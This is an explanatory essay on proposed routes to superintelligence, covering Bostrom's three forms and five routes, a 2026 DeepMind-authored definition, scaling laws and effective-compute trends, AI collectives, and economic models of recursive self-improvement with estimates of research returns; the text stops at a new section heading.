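# Paths to superintelligence: what they would mean for the long run, compared with near-term economic effects

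## What superintelligence is, and the routes that have been proposed

Superintelligence is intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly every domain. Writers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and it is uncertain whether anyone will. People are interested in it because many technologies might lead to it and because it could change a great deal.

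The classic statement of the idea is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (passage reproduced by Bookmate). The argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design, and most later disagreement is about those two quantities.

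### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom established much of the current vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", according to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. He distinguished three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. In *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Chen (2023) quotes Bostrom's example of a software copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. The copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. These numbers are about right, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thinking.

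A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies are a familiar small-scale example, though AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. A research institute with ten million human-level AI workers might qualify. Collectives do best on problems that split into parts, and less well on tasks such as finding a fact on the internet. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the three forms of superintelligence, a person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one.

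A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In Bostrom's analogy, it would be to people roughly what people are to chimpanzees, which would not learn algebra even with unlimited time. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so they differ much more in what they can do directly than in what they can ultimately bring about.

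### A stricter yardstick

The phrase "exceeds humans" doesn't specify which humans, or how many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The first such system would already be superhuman at many of those tasks, because present models are. The paper defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. This excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person but does nothing else.

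A system passes the proposed upper threshold, and counts as a superintelligence, if it reliably does better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The comparison specifies 2010 technology because a group with later tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

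Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. Bostrom's fast emulation, a single mind running at ten thousand times human speed, would do 10,000 years of work in the one year it has, so it would fall short by a factor of twenty even if it had every expert's knowledge. It would lose no time to meetings and misunderstandings, which narrows the gap by an unknown amount. Twenty or more copies of it might pass the test set by Genewein and colleagues. They count a collective of millions of instances as one superintelligence, so it doesn't matter for their test which of Bostrom's forms produces the result.

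How demanding this standard is depends on how much people gain by working together. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists had achieved almost nothing. Another replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The thread leaves the disagreement unresolved and does not include the data behind the first claim. If large groups do add little, beating twenty thousand experts is not much harder than beating the best few of them. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a still higher standard, writing of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

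Genewein and colleagues concede that the strict definition is hard to apply in practice. Nobody can run a ten-year contest against an entire research field, so people might not readily recognise a superintelligence if they had one.

### Two lists of routes

Here, a route is a technological way of getting from today's minds and machines to superintelligence. Bostrom's book lists five routes, and Genewein and colleagues list four, all of which start from AGI. The table shows how the two lists correspond.

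| Bostrom's route (2014) | How it would work | Nearest counterpart in Genewein and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | People build programs that learn, form concepts and handle uncertainty | Scaling, paradigm shifts and recursive improvement |
| Whole brain emulation | Software reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed scan of its structure | None |
| Biological enhancement | Genetic or other biological methods raise human cognitive ability | None |
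| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants connect a brain directly to computers | None |
| Networks and organisations | Better tools and institutions help groups of people to think together | Agent collectives, with AI systems as the members |

Scaling means using larger models, more data and more computing power, an approach that has produced most of the recent progress. It is the only one of the four routes with a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate from. Paradigm shifts are new architectures or training procedures that depart sharply from present practice, and Genewein and colleagues consider them nearly impossible to predict. Agent collectives are groups of AGI systems that work together like a company or trade with one another in a market. In recursive improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which is a modern version of Good's argument.

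The boundaries between these routes are loose. Scaling might never produce a model cleverer than a person, but still make computing so cheap that millions of human-level copies can run at high speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that such a collective would be superintelligence. Whether to list it under scaling or under collectives is mostly a matter of classification.

Emulation, biological enhancement and implants are missing from the later list. Genewein and colleagues do not explain the omission, but it is largely accounted for by their starting point, a world where AGI already exists. The main attraction of these three routes is that they start from the human brain, so they might reach or pass human-level intelligence without anyone first working out how to program it. That attraction mostly disappears once AGI exists. AGI would also have advantages that biology lacks,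 because operators could copy it with its memories intact, pause it, move it to better hardware and speed it up, while an enhanced child would still take two decades to become a researcher. The paper does mention brain uploading, but as a feat that even a superintelligence might not manage.

In a passage that Chen quotes, Bostrom had already judged it fairly likely that AI would come first even if work on emulation went quickly, because partial success at copying brains would show engineers how to build brain-inspired AI. Researchers disagreed about emulation at the time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which 46% of participants at AGI conferences picked emulation as one of the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, compared with 0% among the hundred most cited AI researchers.

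None of this rules out the brain-based routes, which matter most if AI stalls below the human level. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI progress will either plateau before AGI or pass fairly smoothly through it to a weak form of superintelligence.

Several routes can advance at once, and progress on one often helps another. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expected cognitive enhancement to bring machine intelligence closer, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. The routes on the later list are more closely linked. Cheaper computing allows larger collectives, which can do AI research, and that research may produce the new paradigm needed when scaling reaches its limit. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect gains to compound.

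Bostrom also concluded that having many paths makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. This is true to the extent that the paths can fail independently. His five paths relied on quite different sciences, but the four from 2026 all depend to some degree on the same chips, energy and investment. A lasting shortage would hurt all four, so having several paths improves the odds less than it would if they were independent.

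### Where frontier AI stands in late 2026

The later list starts from AGI, which has not yet been reached, at least by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. They report a broad consensus that the current approach is not enough for AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Current systems can still do remarkable things, though often at great expense. The paper's examples include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Releases have not slowed since October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a ten-day period in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to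 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### Four terms for inputs and limits

Arguments about how fast any route could go, and about what automation does to an economy, share a small technical vocabulary.

- **Algorithmic efficiency** is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs 25 units of computing to match a score that used to take 100, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.
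- **Effective compute** is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that doubles its chips while its algorithms become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.
- **Elasticity** is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.4.
- **A bottleneck** is an input that others cannot replace, so that its scarcity limits the whole however plentiful the rest become. If a project takes nine months of thinking and then three months of experiments, instant thinking still leaves three months, and the speed-up can never exceed a factor of four.

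Effective compute measures the inputs to AI, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty, and say that nobody knows how capability responds. If each equal step in capability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, tenfold annual growth produces only one step a year. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. Much of the difference between cautious and dramatic forecasts comes from this relationship.

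### Long-run outcomes and near-term economic effects

Near-term economic effects are changes in jobs, wages, productivity and output over a span of years. Long-run outcomes concern the course of civilisation over centuries or longer, such as whether humanity survives, or who holds power and for how long. The two differ in how long a change lasts, which is hard to judge from its size. Even a large recession ends, whereas an irreversible distribution of power might begin with a change too small to appear in the national accounts.

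The long-run effects of superintelligence and the near-term economic effects of AI could each occur without much of the other. Genewein and colleagues describe a future in which AI gets cheaper but no more capable. If the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. That could transform office work without superintelligence. Conversely, a system that improved itself quickly inside one company could become superintelligent before anything unusual appeared in wage statistics.

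Near-term economic effects and the long-run outcome are probably hard to separate in practice. Money earned by automating ordinary work pays for the next generation of chips, and automating AI research both changes the labour market and offers a route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that the arrival of AGI would bring a single great change, and think a series of transformations may be a better description. In that case, people would be making decisions with very long-lasting consequences during an economic upheaval, with whatever institutions and distribution of wealth it had left them. The questions are then how far the economic changes of the next few years will shape the long-run outcome, and how much weight each should get when there isn't enough attention and money for both.

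## Scaling learning systems and running them in large numbers

A large language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. They can scale up this stage with a larger model, more data or more computing power. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. After training, users can use more computing power on each question by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have started to overtake pretraining as the largest use of computing power.

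### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates the size of a training run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text outside its training data. Its simplest form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from past runs. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The law assumes that developers keep model size and data in proportion. DeepMind's Chinchilla model beat larger models that were trained on too little text for their size.

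Scaling laws are much less useful for predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a common yardstick for the industry and published OpenAI's own figures. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. If these losses are in natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that those abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they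 will be.

Some sudden jumps in ability come partly from the way researchers score tests. If a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right, raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 95% lifts its success rate from 11% to 60%. The underlying improvement is smooth, but it looks sudden to someone who counts only completed tasks.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes two straight lines that fit OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automated research. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, roughly the first line's total fall, so loss probably changed very little between GPT-4 and early 2026.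 Reasoning models arrived in those years, so ability can evidently rise a good deal while pretraining loss barely changes.

The test set comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so loss on it measures how well a model predicts one company's software. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still considers loss a good candidate for tracking progress. He also quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to raw computing power as a measure, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

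### Ten times more effective compute each year

The tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate is the product of three trends.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years at that rate | Length of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: computing per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times | Six decades |
| Investment in computing hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | About a decade |
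| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 59,000 times | About a decade |

Multiplying the annual rates gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth is a factor of ten billion, so someone who can run one AI system today could then run more copies of it than there are people. Without the rounding, the factor would be about 32 billion.

Hardware is the least uncertain of the three. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on which level of performance researchers hold fixed. The figure of 3 comes from image recognition, and a study across many benchmarks found about 6. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The ten-year total would be about five billion using 2.5 and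 about 33 trillion using 6.

Investment is the factor least likely to keep growing at its current pace for a decade. If an industry spent $100 billion a year on computing hardware and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, it would be spending about $61 trillion a year after seven years, roughly half of what the world economy now produces annually. Spending growth would have to slow before then.

Genewein and colleagues therefore do a second calculation, without investment growth, of how quickly the cost of running a fixed workload falls. Hardware improves 1.5 times a year and the efficiency of running models about 3 times, for a combined factor of about 4.5, which they give as "at least 4". At a factor of 4, costs fall about a millionfold in ten years. A billion-dollar job would cost about $250,000 after six years, about $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Since 2023, prices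 for a given benchmark score have fallen faster than this, by 5 to 10 times a year on one estimate and 13 times on another, though competition between sellers accounts for part of the drop.

The second calculation is more robust than the first, but I would not treat its two factors as independent of investment.

 

Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in computing, so a freeze in spending could slow the algorithms too. If only hardware kept improving, costs would take nearly six years to fall tenfold, compared with about 20 months at the fourfold rate. Lower costs for today's workloads also don't make the systems more capable, and new, harder work may need larger models that cost more to run.

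### Capability trends to late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for how capable an AI system is. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

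The other measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow tenfold in a year.

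The two measures agree fairly well. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months if the index rose 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rose 16.4 points a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

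An index score also has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. A small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, we can't tell from a straight line on the index whether progress is steady or accelerating.

Time horizons do have a unit, but calibrating long tasks is expensive. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

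The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. METR's new tasks include some that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

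Performance on real work is lower still. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these lengths by factors of 41 and 33. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers were skilled programmers without an insider's knowledge of the particular job, and insiders can be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

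OpenAI's own figures suggest that the speed of progress depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which barely changed, from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. The length at which they succeed 25% of the time rose from under three hours to about twelve. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. Still, a large gain on long tasks and only a small gain in reliability on short ones would explain why people who look at the same company's data disagree.

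### From one system to millions of copies

Even if scaling took AI only to human level, operators could run very many copies of it. If one AI worker costs $1,000 a day to run, a million of them cost $365 billion a year. If costs fell fourfold each year, the same million would cost about $1.4 billion a year after four years. The starting price could easily be higher. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and those agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks.

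Digital workers would have several advantages over an equally clever human workforce. Developers train a model once, and every copy starts with the resulting skills. Operators can speed copies up with more computing, and a current model can already take in several books in seconds. Identical copies could also learn from each other's experiences. When a neural network learns from an experience, the training algorithm computes a small change to each parameter. A central computer can average these changes across thousands of copies and apply the result to all of them. Today's deployed models mostly can't learn this way because developers freeze their parameters after training. Instead, the models share what they have found through written notes and code, much as people do.

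A million workers need to be organised. They could form a group agent, a collective with its own aims and beliefs, as philosophers have argued some corporations are. A fully automated company might be one. Human organisations need layers of management because people can read and listen to only so much, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI collectives could be far more centralised than human ones.

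The researcher Eric Drexler proposed a looser arrangement in 2019, in which superintelligence could take the form of a growing set of AI services, each with a limited job such as translating, designing chips or checking another service's work. Some would develop new services. Together, he argued, they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, although no part of the system would need long-range goals of its own. The main doubt is whether the market would keep the services separate, because long projects require keeping track of the whole plan, and customers might pay more for one system that can do this.

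How much a collective gains from extra members depends on the task. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, ten copies finish it about five times as fast as one, a hundred copies about nine times, and a million copies just under ten times. Running each copy faster also shortens the sequential steps, which adding copies can't do. Researchers have begun to look for "multi-agent scaling laws", and Genewein and colleagues report that the results depend on how well a task can be divided and how the group is organised. Extra agents can save time while raising the total cost.

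Copies of one model may also share its mistakes. If 101 systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single system. Human groups gain from specialists who know different things, while today's AI collectives gain mostly from working in parallel. Whether copies of one model can match the benefits of real diversity is an open question. The case for reaching superintelligence by running many systems is therefore strongest for work that divides easily and has checkable results.

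### Where scaling could run out

The supply of high-quality human text for training models is finite, and Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that developers will exhaust it later this decade. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stagnate or deteriorate, but filtered output can improve them. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, 64 independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A checker can identify a correct answer, and developers can train the next model to produce it on the first attempt. AlphaZero used a similar process to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games.

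This reply works where a checker exists, as for proofs, programs and games. It is much less convincing for choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument, where METR still finds models weak. Pretraining itself so far shows no sign of plateauing. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) draws this conclusion from OpenAI's loss figures, but those figures are for code, which is easy to check.

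**Power and capital.** Larger training runs need more electricity, chips and money, and fast enough connections between thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and broader economic growth as possible constraints on computing. Optimists reply that AI earns revenue, which pays for the next round of hardware. That can continue only while revenue keeps up with costs, which have been multiplying by 2.5 each year. If spending levelled off and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year, and each tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of a year or slightly less. The slowdown would be severe only if algorithmic progress faltered as well.

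Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that predicting text does not give a system a good enough model of the physical world to plan. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has a related worry about an "abstraction barrier". Current models learn concepts that people have already extracted from the world and put into words. A model trained on an equally large body of text from before Newton, with no calculus and no concept of universal gravitation, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

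One reply is that frontier systems now learn by acting in simulated environments and using tools, as well as by predicting text. Their recent results in mathematics are also some evidence against the critics, but they don't refute either one, because mathematics already has its concepts in symbolic form. Genewein and colleagues add that a collective could be superintelligent even if the barrier held each member at human level. This answers Lerchner but not LeCun, who doubts that language models will reach human level at all.

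A theoretical argument also supports scaling. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Recent work suggests that good prediction could account for most of AIXI's ability, and pretraining a huge model to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor. Adding planning to a good enough predictor might then be enough to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Brute-force approximations of AIXI also need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains.

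**The need for a new paradigm.** Present methods need additions even to reach AGI. Longer memory, learning after deployment and better planning could all be extensions of existing models, and large research communities are working on them. A paradigm shift, such as a move to brain-like hardware, would be a larger and less predictable change. Researchers would probably search harder for one if scaling slowed, and cheap computing would let them try more ideas, so limits to current methods might delay superintelligence without preventing it.

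### What would show that scaling had stalled

A flat loss curve would be poor evidence on its own that scaling is failing, given how much models improved between GPT-4 and early 2026. A better test would compare each model's loss with the computing used to train it, which would distinguish two problems that look the same when loss is plotted against release date. If new models kept having higher loss than the earlier trend predicted for their computing, scaling itself would be failing. If they stayed on the trend but developers stopped building larger ones, the problem would be money or electricity.

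*METR time horizons*, a LessWrong forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. A company can increase computing for reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget while that share is small, but the two have to grow together once it is large. Reinforcement learning and related training now rival pretraining in cost, yet METR's November update shows no slowdown. A return to threefold growth would mean a doubling time of about seven and a half months. If the doubling time is still under four months at the end of 2027, the argument was wrong.

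Progress from scaling could also stall for some kinds of work and continue for others. The length of programming tasks that models can complete might keep doubling while models got no better at designing evaluations or choosing research questions, and the headline charts would hardly show the difference. METR's judgement tasks are too new to show a trend.

Staff from METR, an outside organization, worked with internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stall progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They have little confidence in that conclusion because they changed their minds about the obstacles several times during the work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers can't check the reasoning.

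## Recursive self-improvement and the condition for acceleration

People have done most of the research behind today's AI, and companies have sustained progress by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. With recursive self-improvement, AI systems would help build their own successors. Good assumed this loop would end in an explosion, but that depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI adds research effort, which brings the next improvement sooner. But each improvement also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find, so the next one takes more effort. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two effects.

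### Jones's equation with AI as the workforce

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers who duplicate their colleagues' work or have to wait for their colleagues' results. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that quadruples its staff only doubles its output of ideas.

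The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λA^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve. A workforce of fixed size can't keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate if β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that traditional industries from farming to semiconductors fit this pattern, and have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

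Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the substitution that recent models make. The amount of research labour becomes the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so L = CA. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

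dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then δC^λA^(λ−β). With a fixed stock of chips, its path depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, efficiency keeps improving, but at a falling rate. If they are equal, growth is exponential. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. This ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

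Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both notations, but the values differ. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, λ/β is 1.5, while Ord's r is 1.33. From here on, r means λ/β.

The substitution L = CA makes an unstated assumption about which kind of efficiency is improving. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, separate two cases. If models need less compute to run, a laboratory can run proportionally more of them, and the substitution is sound. If models need less compute to train, the laboratory can train a more capable model on the same chips, and anyone using the substitution has to decide how many extra researchers the added capability is equivalent to. The usual assumption is that research effort rises in proportion, but Chan and colleagues call this potentially questionable, and nobody has good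 evidence either way.

Ord therefore says that the model describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same quality. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive. Adding workers helps only if they are good enough to begin with, and an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little.

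### What r above or below 1 would do

Suppose that AI has just taken over all the research at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and that λ is 1. If efficiency is tripling every year at that moment, the next doubling takes 7.6 months.

If r is 1.5, then β is 2/3, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, then β is 1.25. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−1/4), or 0.84, and takes about 19% more time than the one before.

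| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.0 months | 7.6 months | 15.2 months |
| Time until efficiency has risen 32-fold | 2.1 years | 3.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Time until it has risen about 1,000-fold | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 15.6 years |

The cases stay fairly close together for the first couple of years and then separate quickly, so an observer might need a long time to tell which one was happening. With r at 1.5, the equation reaches infinity less than four months after the thousandfold mark. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model stops applying before then. He also shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time each trip around the loop takes shrinks towards zero.

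The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is at the start. Automation might make research much faster immediately, so a value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee a gentle transition. For example, if automation made progress ten times faster and r was 0.8, progress would slow from then on, but efficiency would still rise about 10,000-fold over three years before the pace fell back to its level before automation.

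The size of the initial jump is hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In a set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as present systems, these figures imply a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

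The equation breaks down with these numbers. If λ is 1, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would speed up research 10,000-fold, so a year of progress would take less than an hour. Experiments don't finish that quickly, and some discoveries have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, research would speed up a hundredfold, still far outside anything researchers have observed. The equation comes from economies in which the workforce and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, so it is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

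### Estimates of r

The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI article covering computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting each field's papers per year in a public database, then compared the growth in papers with estimates of how quickly the field's algorithms had become more efficient.

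The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is very large. Language models have the highest central estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which covers outcomes from progress that quickly dies out to very rapid acceleration.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in the data. A count of language papers misses the effort that went into inventing residual connections, an important technique that language models borrowed from computer vision. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true r is higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

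Chan and colleagues add a reason to think the estimates are too high. Computing power grew very quickly over the same years, and some algorithms, including the transformer architecture behind current language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. So some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may be due to bigger computers. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

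Ho and Whitfill also tried a different method, estimating r from OpenAI alone between 2022 and 2025 rather than from a whole field. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models grew about threefold a year. If computing counts for two thirds of the research input and staff for one third, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew slightly more slowly than input, which gives an r of about 0.96.

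If AI adds researchers but not chips, and computing accounts for two thirds of the research input, this method implies that the extra researchers deliver only a third of the benefit. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r should then be cut to a third of its measured value, which lowers their central range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63 and puts all of their estimates below 1. Whether experiments limit research this much is disputed, but the headline estimates support an explosion only if experiments mostly don't limit it.

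Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that AI software had probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that both papers draw heavily on one earlier set of estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's method of counting papers also comes from previous work. Several publications put r above 1, but they are not entirely independent and rest on a small amount of data about the same few years.

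Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from this kind of data. They would prefer experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each team discovers. These would be expensive, and testing whether a discovery still works at the largest scale would require a frontier company's computers.

### How much AI research AI already does

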